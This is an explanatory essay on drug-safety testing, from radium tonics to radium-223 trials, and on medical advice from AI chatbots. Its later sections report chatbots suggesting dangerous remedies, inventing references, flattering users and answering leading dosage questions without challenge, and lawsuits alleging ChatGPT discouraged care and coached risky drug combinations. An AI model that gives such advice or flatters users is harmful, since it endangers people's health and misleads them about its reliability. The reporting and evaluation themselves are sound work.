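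A trial needs far fewer people to detect a common harm. The drug in the opening example, which kills five extra patients in every hundred, would raise the death rate from 10 to 15 per cent. By the same standard, a trial could detect this with about 700 patients in each group. Rush said he saw or prescribed for a hundred patients on a single day in 1793, so a few Philadelphia doctors could have treated enough patients within weeks. But they already believed the purge worked, so they saw no reason to withhold it from half their patients.

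### When the harm comes years later

The earliest cancers caused by radium appeared five years after first exposure, so researchers would have seen none in a six-month trial of Radithor, even with a million participants.

Modern trials have the same limit. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), an international guideline for drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, calls for testing a new drug on about 1,500 people in all, with 300 to 600 of them taking it for six months and 100 for a year. According to the guideline, these tests cannot be expected to find harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. If none of the 100 people has a serious reaction during the year, the true rate for that year may still be 3 per cent.

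These numbers are reasonable for most drugs, because most side effects begin within a few months, but Radithor is an exception. Daugherty quotes Ruth Lamb of the FDA, who wrote in 1936 that the minimum course was one bottle a day for three to five months, or two or three a day in severe cases. Three a day for five months is about 450 bottles. If a patient absorbed a fifth of the radium, that would be about 90 microcuries each of radium-226 and radium-228. Counting each microcurie of radium-228 as 2.5 microcuries of radium-226, as in the American studies of bone sarcoma, gives a total of 315 microcuries, about three times the lowest reliably estimated dose that preceded a sarcoma. A trial that followed Bailey's directions exactly could have given people a dangerous dose and ended years before the first tumour appeared.

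The guideline calls for larger or longer studies when there is reason to expect a late harm. The way the body handles a drug can be such a reason. For radium, researchers could have learned this within weeks by comparing how much a few volunteers swallowed with how much they excreted. W. P. Norris's formula suggests what they would have found. Someone who drank one bottle of Radithor a day for a year and absorbed a fifth of the radium would be carrying about 3.7 microcuries of radium-226 on the last day, 37 times the limit that an American committee set in 1941. Much of it would leave the body over the following months, but some would stay for life.

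That measurement alone would not have shown that radium caused cancer, but it would have been a strong reason not to sell the drink as a tonic, because doctors already knew that alpha rays killed living cells. The instruments existed by 1925, when Harrison Martland was detecting radon in dial painters' breath. Doctors had no comparable test for mercury in 1805, when John Warren had a chemist test the blood and saliva of a heavily dosed patient and the chemist found nothing.

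Animal studies can also warn of harm, but the choice of animal matters. Rats tolerate much more radium than people do, so a researcher who gave them a human-sized dose might well have declared it safe. Thalidomide causes deformities in rabbits but few in rats. Researchers partly compensate by using several species and very large doses, and by examining the organs of animals that seem healthy. Such tests would probably have exposed calomel's damage to the kidneys, but they might well have missed pink disease, which struck only a small minority of children.

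Drugs that people have used for a long time still need animal studies. In 1975 an expert panel rated two familiar laxatives, danthron and phenolphthalein, as safe. FDA's *Laxative Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use* (1999) reversed that judgment after rodent studies had linked both to tumours. The studies did not prove that either drug had caused cancer in people, but constipation is seldom serious enough to justify the risk when other laxatives are available.

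Some harms will appear only after a drug is on sale. Each family doctor saw too few cases of pink disease to find its cause. A central office that received every doctor's cases could have compared the sick babies with healthy babies of the same age and asked which had taken teething powders. If 27 of 30 sick babies had taken the powders and only 10 of 30 healthy ones had, the difference would have been very unlikely to arise by chance. Because such a study starts with babies who are already ill, it can find a rare harm without following thousands of children.

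Voluntary reports would have worked much less well for radium, because few doctors would connect a tumour with a tonic that the patient had drunk thirty years earlier. Researchers had to list the people exposed and trace them for decades to count the cancers. Doctors can learn from this kind of follow-up how dangerous a drug was, but too late to protect the people who were traced.

### Radium-223

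Radium returned to American medicine in 2013 as a treatment for men whose prostate cancer had spread to the bones and no longer responded to hormone treatment. The drug, radium-223, loses half its activity in about eleven days. ONS Voice, a publication for cancer nurses, explains that it imitates calcium and settles where bone is growing fastest, such as around these tumours. The radium in Radithor settled in bone for the same chemical reason, but the people who took it had no bone tumours to treat.

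Each injection contains a sizeable dose of radium-223, 1.35 microcuries per kilogram of body weight, so a 70-kilogram man gets about 95 microcuries at a time and 570 over the six injections. A microcurie of radium-223 does less total damage than a microcurie of radium-226 that stays in the bones, because radium-223 decays so quickly.

In *Alpha Emitter Radium-223 and Survival in Metastatic Prostate Cancer*, Parker, Nilsson and colleagues tested radium-223 on 921 men. According to The ASCO Post's *ALSYMPCA trial updated analysis of survival with radium 223 treatment*, 614 were randomly assigned to radium-223 and 307 to placebo injections, and neither the men nor their doctors knew who had which. All also received the best standard care. Median survival was 14.9 months with radium-223 and 11.3 months without it. At any given time, the men who took it were about 30 per cent less likely to die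 than the others, with a margin of error from 17 to 42 per cent. They also had fewer adverse events.

A doctor who gave the drug without a control group would have seen most of his patients die within a year and a half, and might well have concluded that it was useless. Doctors made the opposite mistake with calomel, concluding that it worked because most of their patients recovered.

The trial did not show that radium-223 causes no late cancers. The German patients injected with radium-224, which decays even faster, developed bone tumours years later. But half the men in the control group died within a year, so a tumour that takes five years or more to appear was a much smaller danger to them than the cancer they already had. A healthy man of thirty with a sore arm would have good reason to refuse the same injection.

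Doctors then hoped that radium-223 would work even better with abiraterone, another approved drug for prostate cancer. A second trial, ERA 223, gave abiraterone to 806 men and added radium-223 or a placebo. UroToday's *Decreased Fracture Rate by Mandating Bone-protecting Agents* (2019) reports that researchers unblinded the trial early because they found more fractures and deaths in the radium group. In the final figures, 29 per cent of the men who took both drugs had fractures, compared with 11 per cent of those on abiraterone and placebo. The combination also did not delay painful or disabling bone problems. American and European regulators advised doctors not to use it.

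A trial with about 75 men in each group could detect a difference that large. Without such a comparison, a doctor who saw a few more broken bones could easily blame the cancer, because fractures are common in men with this disease. Spratt, a commentator whom Cowen (2019) quotes, concluded that data from early-access schemes or from patients after approval should not be the only evidence on the safety of combining approved drugs. Researchers in another trial, which combined radium-223 with a different drug, responded to the result by making bone-protecting medicine compulsory and then saw fewer fractures.

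### The cost of delay

Testing takes years, and people who might have benefited from a drug can die in the meantime. If a year's delay kept radium-223 from 10,000 men who would each have gained 3.6 months of life, they would have lost 3,000 years in total, and nobody would have known which men had lost that time. When a regulator approves a poison, the victims can be identified and their families can testify before Congress. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

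The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 amendments in 1973. He calculated that the number of new drugs reaching American patients had fallen by more than half since the law passed, and he found little sign that the drugs had improved. Other critics pointed to beta blockers, heart drugs that European doctors could prescribe years before American doctors could. Trials later showed that some of them prevented deaths among heart attack survivors, which in a country as large as the United States meant thousands of lives saved a year.

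This evidence shows that delay does real harm, but it is weaker as a case against testing. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too, so the law can't explain the whole decline. Peltzman judged the quality of drugs partly by how well they sold over time, assuming that doctors and patients soon learn to avoid a bad one, but calomel sold well for more than two centuries. Long use of practolol, one of the European beta blockers, damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

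The calculation about 10,000 men also depends on a figure from the trial. Before the trial, nobody knew whether radium-223 would lengthen patients' lives, and adding it to abiraterone had seemed just as promising. Without trials, patients would have had both treatments sooner, but their doctors would have had trouble telling which one caused fractures.

Researchers can shorten the wait by planning an early look at the results. In the radium-223 trial, this look showed a clear benefit, so they stopped the trial. Mihalovic (2013), in *Radium-223 Improves Overall Survival in Prostate Cancer*, notes that the men on placebo could switch to the drug. It can be sensible for a dying patient with no other treatment to accept a drug on much thinner evidence.

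The argument from delay is therefore strongest for serious diseases and promising drugs, and weak for a cure-all that people take for minor complaints. Treatment for Byers's injured arm or a baby's teething, for example, could have waited for a trial. By similar reasoning, the 1995 guideline says that a drug may need a larger safety study if its benefit is small or if healthy people will take it.

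## Remedies suggested by AI chatbots: cases, audits and lawsuits

A 60-year-old man ate sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His doctors described his illness in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is still the best-documented poisoning linked to a chatbot's advice. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and composes a new answer each time, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

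### Sodium bromide in place of salt

The man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and was surprised to find advice only on cutting sodium, not chloride. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. He told his doctors he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and he bought sodium bromide online.

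The body needs chloride and clears bromide slowly. About half of a dose remains after twelve days, so someone who takes the same amount every day eventually carries roughly seventeen days' worth. A person who eats little chloride clears bromide even more slowly. The man would therefore have had no warning from the first few meals.

The man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he said he took no medicines or supplements. A blood test gave a falsely high chloride reading because the instrument registers large amounts of bromide as chloride. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. The doctors held him involuntarily and gave him intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic.

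As he improved, he told them about the salt and his recent acne, tiredness, thirst and unsteadiness. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3). He left hospital after three weeks and was still well two weeks later without the antipsychotic.

The diagnosis of bromide poisoning, or bromism, is convincing. The man's very restricted diet had also left him with a vitamin B12 deficiency, which can itself cause psychosis, but the deficiency would not explain his acne or the bromide in his blood.

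The evidence about ChatGPT is much weaker. The doctors never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that the man had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm it. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, and the doctors thought the answer he read was probably about those. He had also come up with the idea of giving up chloride and designed the experiment himself.

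In the early twentieth century, people commonly took bromide for insomnia, hysteria and anxiety, and bromism may have contributed to as many as 8 per cent of psychiatric admissions. The FDA removed bromide from American medicines between 1975 and 1989, but this did not protect the man, who had bought his as a chemical. Doctors had also reported recent cases of bromism involving supplements and sedatives, so chatbot advice is not the only route to bromide poisoning.

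In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question, guessing at the wording because nobody knows exactly what he typed (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). None suggested bromide, although Illingworth thought their answers to common health questions left important things out. The result is encouraging, but four answers are too few to rule out a rare mistake. If chatbots suggested bromide once in every thousand answers, a person who asked four times would miss it more than 99 per cent of the time.

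### Audits of chatbots' answers

Researchers have tried to measure how often chatbots give dangerous advice by asking them a fixed set of questions and grading the answers, since a single poisoning can't show how common such advice is.

In April 2026, BMJ Group announced the results of an audit of AI chatbots in the journal BMJ Open. In February 2025, the researchers had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary person to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. Of the 250 answers, 30 per cent were somewhat problematic and 20 per cent were highly problematic.

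The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. The proportion of bad answers to ordinary questions could be much lower than half. The audit is more useful for showing where chatbots were weak. They did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, which was the subject of the bromide question. About 40 of the 50 highly problematic answers were to open-ended questions. The chatbots answered nearly every question confidently and refused only twice, so a reader would have had trouble telling good answers from bad.

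Draelos and colleagues audited chatbots using the kinds of questions patients ask when they want medical advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that they rated between 22 per cent (Claude) and 43 per cent (Llama) of the answers problematic. They judged 5 per cent of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13 per cent of those from Llama and GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. Even these lower rates are high for something people consult without supervision.

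Checking a chatbot's sources protects readers only if the sources exist. In the rosacea study, which tested newer models on questions about that skin condition, 18 to 50 per cent of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were 10 to 58 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific reference for 70 per cent of the questions.

Real sources can mislead too. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4 per cent led to businesses that sold treatments, and only 3.7 per cent led to governments and other public institutions.

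| Chatbot | Share of links that led to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

These figures count links and do not measure the quality of the answers. A chatbot could link to a clinic and still correctly tell the user that the clinic's treatment is unproven. But the large differences between chatbots suggest that companies can do a lot to keep links to sellers out of the answers.

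Some sellers may have learned how to get chatbots to link to them. About 200 of the nearly 1,200 commercial links went to clinics that offered applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy unrelated to stem cells, which the researchers had not asked about. The researchers think the clinics wrote web pages about stem cells to appear in searches on the subject.

The newest audit, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, from November 2026, had better results. Researchers collected 11 answers from each of four chatbots about a wrist cartilage injury. Four answers from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained something inaccurate or misleading, while none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did. None of the 44 answers met the researchers' definition of potentially harmful advice.

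Finding no harmful answers out of 44 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, by the rule of three. A wrist injury is also much less likely to attract misinformation than stem cells or diets. The chatbots have probably improved since February 2025, but the two audits used such different questions that comparing them cannot show by how much.

Advice to delay care can be as dangerous as a bad remedy. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records and ask about them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how urgently it told imaginary patients to seek care. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of the emergencies and overestimated that of 64.8 per cent of the cases that people could have treated at home. When the case description included a friend or relative who played down the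 symptoms, its recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said that ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies but struggled when it had to judge how long a patient could safely wait (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). OpenAI objected that people do not use ChatGPT the way the study did. That is a fair criticism of any test with written cases, but real users may describe their symptoms less clearly than a doctor who writes a test.

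Another test had nearly the opposite result. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) includes 112 answers from GPT-4o, 28 of them about emergencies. GPT-4o recognised all 28 emergencies but judged only 42 per cent of cases correctly overall, and it tended to overestimate the urgency of the less serious ones. A chatbot can avoid missing emergencies by sending nearly everyone to hospital, so a low rate of missed emergencies means little without the rate of false alarms.

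All of these audits assess what a chatbot writes, not what happens to readers, who might ignore bad advice or misunderstand good advice.

### Why users do worse than the model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to medical scenarios with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might cause the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

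The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 33 in 100 chatbot users named one, for example, about 46 in 100 people in the control group would have done so.

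The chatbots had no clear effect on what people decided to do. About 43 per cent of all participants chose the right response, and most of the wrong choices were not urgent enough.

The researchers also checked whether the models had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversations.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
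|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models lost much of their accuracy before the participants had decided anything, mainly because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean told Riddle.

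A doctor deals with this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the one finally accepted. A model given a complete written case skips this questioning, because somebody else has already decided which facts matter.

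Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to Riddle, the second was also told to take aspirin, which makes blood less likely to clot.

Then the participants had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39 per cent were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

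The usual ways of testing a model would not have revealed any of this. The researchers also tested the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on these questions while the people who used it scored below 20 on the scenarios. When language models played the patients, they did better than the real people, and their results were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. The doctor Helen Salisbury, writing in the BMJ (Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*), compares this to the gap between how drugs perform in a test tube and how they perform in a patient.

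The trial has limits. It paid participants £2.25 each to imagine an illness, and someone with a real and frightening headache might give more detail or go to hospital whatever the chatbot recommended. The scenarios involved common conditions, which suits people who search the internet. The models date from 2024. OpenAI told Riddle that it has since dealt with some of the problems, and a newer model that asks better questions could well close part of the gap, but confirming this would require another trial with real users.

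Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* reports that Monica Agrawal and her colleagues at Duke University collected 11,000 real conversations with chatbots. Many people asked leading questions, such as what dose of a particular drug they should take, when the drug may have been wrong for them. Language models tend to produce answers that please users, so they often answer such questions without challenging the assumption. In one conversation, a chatbot warned that only professionals should carry out a certain procedure and then gave instructions for doing it at home.

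The man who ate bromide may have asked a question like this. If he asked what could replace chloride, he had already decided to give it up. Bromide is a correct answer for a chemist, but it is dangerous to use in food.

### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots have also helped people. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper story about a child with chronic pain whose condition ChatGPT identified after 17 doctors had failed to. Such stories have the same weakness as grateful letters about a patent medicine, but a correct diagnosis is easier to verify than a cure because doctors can confirm it with tests.

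There is much stronger evidence that the models contain a lot of medical knowledge. They have matched or beaten doctors in some studies of diagnostic reasoning. Bean and colleagues mention one in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one. The model alone did better than both groups, so a doctor who simply accepted its answer would have been right more often.

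Evidence that patients get better is harder to find. A randomised trial published in 2025 tested Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, on about 200 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used it for four weeks reported that their symptoms improved more than those on a waiting list did. Unlike the audits, the trial had a control group and measured how patients felt. However, people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers also monitored the conversations for safety, so the result does not easily apply to someone using a general-purpose chatbot alone.

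Researchers have also begun to try diagnostic chatbots in ordinary clinics. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) took place in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study is a sensible first step, but it mainly tests whether doctors and patients can use a system rather than whether it improves patients' health.

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots because many cannot easily see or afford a doctor. He told Riddle that the advice is much better than nothing and better than a second cousin's. This is the right comparison for someone with no access to a doctor. In the user trial, people who used chatbots did no better than people who searched the internet, which somewhat weakens his case, but newer models may do better.

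Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, advises people not to use chatbots to judge an emergency. He recommends them for preparing for an appointment or making sense of one afterwards, which is much safer because a doctor can correct a mistake before the patient acts on it. But *CARE-Bench* cites a survey in which 41 per cent of those who had asked AI about their health said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

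OpenAI reports that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, so even rare effects would matter. If the answers seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be 400 people a day, and if they prompted one in 10,000 to get lifesaving treatment, that would be 4,000, though nobody has measured either rate.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several people have sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. Their complaints contain allegations that no court has yet tested.

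Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued on 22 July 2026. According to Reuters' summary of his complaint, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), he says he consulted GPT-4o about dizzy spells in 2025 and that it recommended limiting his movement and staying at home. Quartz (2026) adds that the chatbot allegedly advised him to rest in a recliner and to seek professional help only after eight to ten more episodes. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly replied that this was probably not dangerous. He went into hospital the next day with a pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lungs' arteries), which nearly killed him.

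If the complaint is accurate, the advice may have helped cause the embolism as well as delaying his treatment. Clots often form in the deep veins of the legs when a person keeps still, and they can then travel to the lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors thought that lack of movement had probably brought on the embolism. To prove his case, he would still have to show that he would have moved more or seen a doctor sooner without ChatGPT.

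Winters also says that ChatGPT at first advised him to see a professional, but that this advice disappeared over the following months. He says the chatbot used religious language to hold his attention and, after he left hospital, urged him to avoid the rehabilitation his doctors had recommended. The audits mostly ask single questions, so they would probably have missed a change of this kind. His account also fits a known fault in GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering and agreeable after an update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and later withdrew.

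OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He said that attributing people's medical decisions entirely to chatbots oversimplifies the problem and could keep people from useful tools. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

Two more lawsuits became public in October. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began to consult it. The dates alone don't show that the chatbot caused his illness, since someone whose mental health is already worsening may turn to a chatbot for help.

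Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died earlier in 2026. They say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. Reducing such a drug too quickly can cause fatal seizures, so doctors supervise the process closely. The court would need to determine whether she followed the schedule and whether she would have stopped the drug anyway.

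Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports an earlier case, in which the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May. They say that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drug use with him but began to coach him after a model change in 2024. They allege that on the day of his overdose it recommended combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant drug with opioid-like effects. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version he used was no longer available.

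These lawsuits could provide better evidence than the bromide report if the complete conversations survive, because a court could then read what the chatbot wrote. So far the public has mostly seen passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected. The lawsuits also can't be used to estimate how common such harm is, because people helped by a chatbot do not sue.

### Rules on a chatbot's health advice

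In the United States, a company can release a general-purpose chatbot that answers medical questions without first showing a regulator that the answers are safe. If the chatbot recommends a supplement, the 1994 law means the product may not have had a safety review either.

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. OpenAI's terms state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that users should not rely on the answers as a substitute for professional advice. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to these terms when Live Science asked about the bromide case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

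A disclaimer may not settle how a product is regulated, because the FDA can also consider how the company promotes it. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, the lawyers for Winters argue that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a resource for people seeking medical information. ChatGPT Health makes OpenAI's position harder to defend, since a company that invites people to upload their medical records should expect them to act on the replies. Whether European law treats a product as a medical device also depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

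The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, which state laws forbid. Legislators wrote these laws for people, and the courts have yet to decide whether a company breaks them when its software gives personal advice on drugs and doses. A newer California provision, which the Nelson family also cites, prohibits AI from giving the false impression that its medical advice comes from a licensed professional. A chatbot that makes clear it is not a doctor could comply with this provision and still recommend a dangerous dose.

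That leaves the ordinary law on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices, which mostly applies after someone has been harmed. A court can also order a company to change its product. Winters wants OpenAI to make ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help, and to pause the release of ChatGPT Health until outside auditors have examined its safety. Ending the conversation could leave a frightened person with nobody to ask, so the chatbot would at least need to direct the user to emergency care first.

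HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, does not apply to the companies behind popular chatbots, according to a New York Times article quoted in *ChatGPT Health and OpenAI Healthcare* (2026). A patient's records therefore lose that protection when the patient uploads them to a chatbot.

Doctors and the federal government have moved in different directions. In April 2026, the American Medical Association asked for stricter regulation (Aguilar, 2026, *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI*). In September, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The White House launched its own chatbot the same day, promising simple answers from official sources (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Kennedy may be right about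 the models' medical knowledge, but in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who consulted a well-informed model identified fewer conditions than people who did not.

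## How far the comparison with AI-endorsed remedies holds

A language model learns from what people have written, so it can learn their mistakes. This is the main reason to compare calomel with an AI-endorsed remedy, meaning a treatment that someone takes because an AI system suggested it or called it safe. Suppose a language model had been trained in 1830 on every medical book then in print. Most of those books recommended calomel for fevers, liver complaints and children's illnesses, although no controlled trials of it had been done. The model would have learned to imitate them, so it would probably have recommended calomel too, with a fluent explanation about bile and salivation. It might have mentioned critics such as James Hamilton, but far more of its training text would have come from doctors who used the drug.

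A patient could not have told from the answer that quinine was an effective drug and calomel a harmful one, because the model would have recommended both in the same confident tone.

A model close to this imaginary one now exists. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its training data was 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents.

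The cutoff falls in the middle of the radium story. Text from before 1931 includes C. Everett Field's praise of radium injections and the advertisements for Radithor, but also Harrison Martland's 1925 paper on the dial painters. It predates Eben Byers's death in 1932. It would also contain little or nothing to connect teething powders with pink disease, since doctors did not find high levels of mercury in the sick children until 1948.

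Levine and colleagues tested Talkie on programming, arithmetic, general knowledge and how improbable it rated later events, but they report no test of its medical advice. Such a test would have to account for modern influences on the model. Some later facts leaked into the training text, so Talkie can reproduce a little information about the Second World War and might also reproduce some later medicine. Modern Claude models also helped train it to hold a conversation. If Talkie advised a parent to see a doctor before giving a baby calomel, the caution might come from Claude rather than reflect medical opinion in 1930.

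A researcher could partly address this problem with a second model that Levine and colleagues built, which has the same design as Talkie but was trained on modern web pages. Doctors could grade both models' answers to the same questions without knowing which model each answer came from. Even then, some of Talkie's bad answers might come from errors in the scanned text rather than from old medicine.

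### Outdated advice in modern models

Modern models repeat some outdated medical claims, though one of the best-known figures for this is less alarming than it looks. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) identified 512 medical questions on which a later review from Cochrane, which collects and weighs medical studies, had changed the verdict. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not say whether long-term antibiotics prevented repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little.

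The researchers asked eight models whether the evidence supported each treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32 and 41 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three answers would give it 33 per cent of the time, and always answering "insufficient" would give it 46 per cent of the time, because that was the old verdict on 237 of the questions. The models often failed to give the latest verdict, but this is only weak evidence that they had memorised the old one. Many outdated answers would also have been too cautious, since the most common change was from insufficient evidence to a definite answer.

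The study has better evidence about how old claims could dominate a model's training. Vladika and colleagues searched the published training text of OLMo 2, one of the eight models, for the titles of the Cochrane reviews. They found that older reviews appeared more often, because other writers had had more time to mention them. Similarly, a correction to the praise for a popular remedy starts out with far fewer mentions than the praise itself.

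All eight models came out between August 2023 and January 2025. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested some stronger models with 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that medical societies had revised. Each question offered the current recommendation, the old one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know".

| Model | Current recommendation | Old recommendation | Other wrong answer | "I don't know" |
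|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% |

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation nearly five times as often as the old one, which counts against the idea that models default to outdated advice. The models were also much worse at recalling a guideline's earlier recommendations than its current ones.

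The pattern of mistakes fits the comparison with calomel better. When GPT-5 chose a wrong answer, it chose the old recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the much smaller Llama model. Random mistakes would have given 33 per cent. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes doctors once made. Part of the difference may arise simply because an old recommendation is usually the most plausible wrong answer.

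The models were also less accurate on newer guidelines. The decline was gradual, with no sudden drop at the date their training text ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent recommendations appear less often in that text.

Letting the model look up the guideline does not always help. In a further test, one search system raised GPT-5's score on current guidance from 79.7 to 85.3 per cent, but another lowered it to 76.6. In one failure, the model found the right guideline along with other web pages and still chose the wrong answer.

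In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made the task easier by supplying the new evidence. For each of 1,709 revisions, they gave 14 models an old recommendation together with text from the revised guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0 per cent of cases, gave clinically correct advice in 91.6 per cent, and included everything that mattered in the revision in 77.9 per cent.

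An incomplete answer can still be good advice. Two doctors checked 300 answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, and judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically incorrect. It is more worrying that about one in twelve of the best model's answers was clinically incorrect even though the model had the new guideline. Another AI model did most of the grading, but its grades for clinical correctness matched the doctors' in roughly nine cases out of ten.

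Few of these mistakes involved clinging to old advice, as calomel's defenders did. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9 per cent of its answers, and in 4.3 per cent when Zeng and colleagues told it to put the new evidence first. More often it left out a condition or overstated how strong a recommendation was. It did best when a revision simply withdrew a recommendation. A model that had read a guideline withdrawing calomel would therefore probably stop recommending it, but no such guideline existed in 1830.

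### An invented disease

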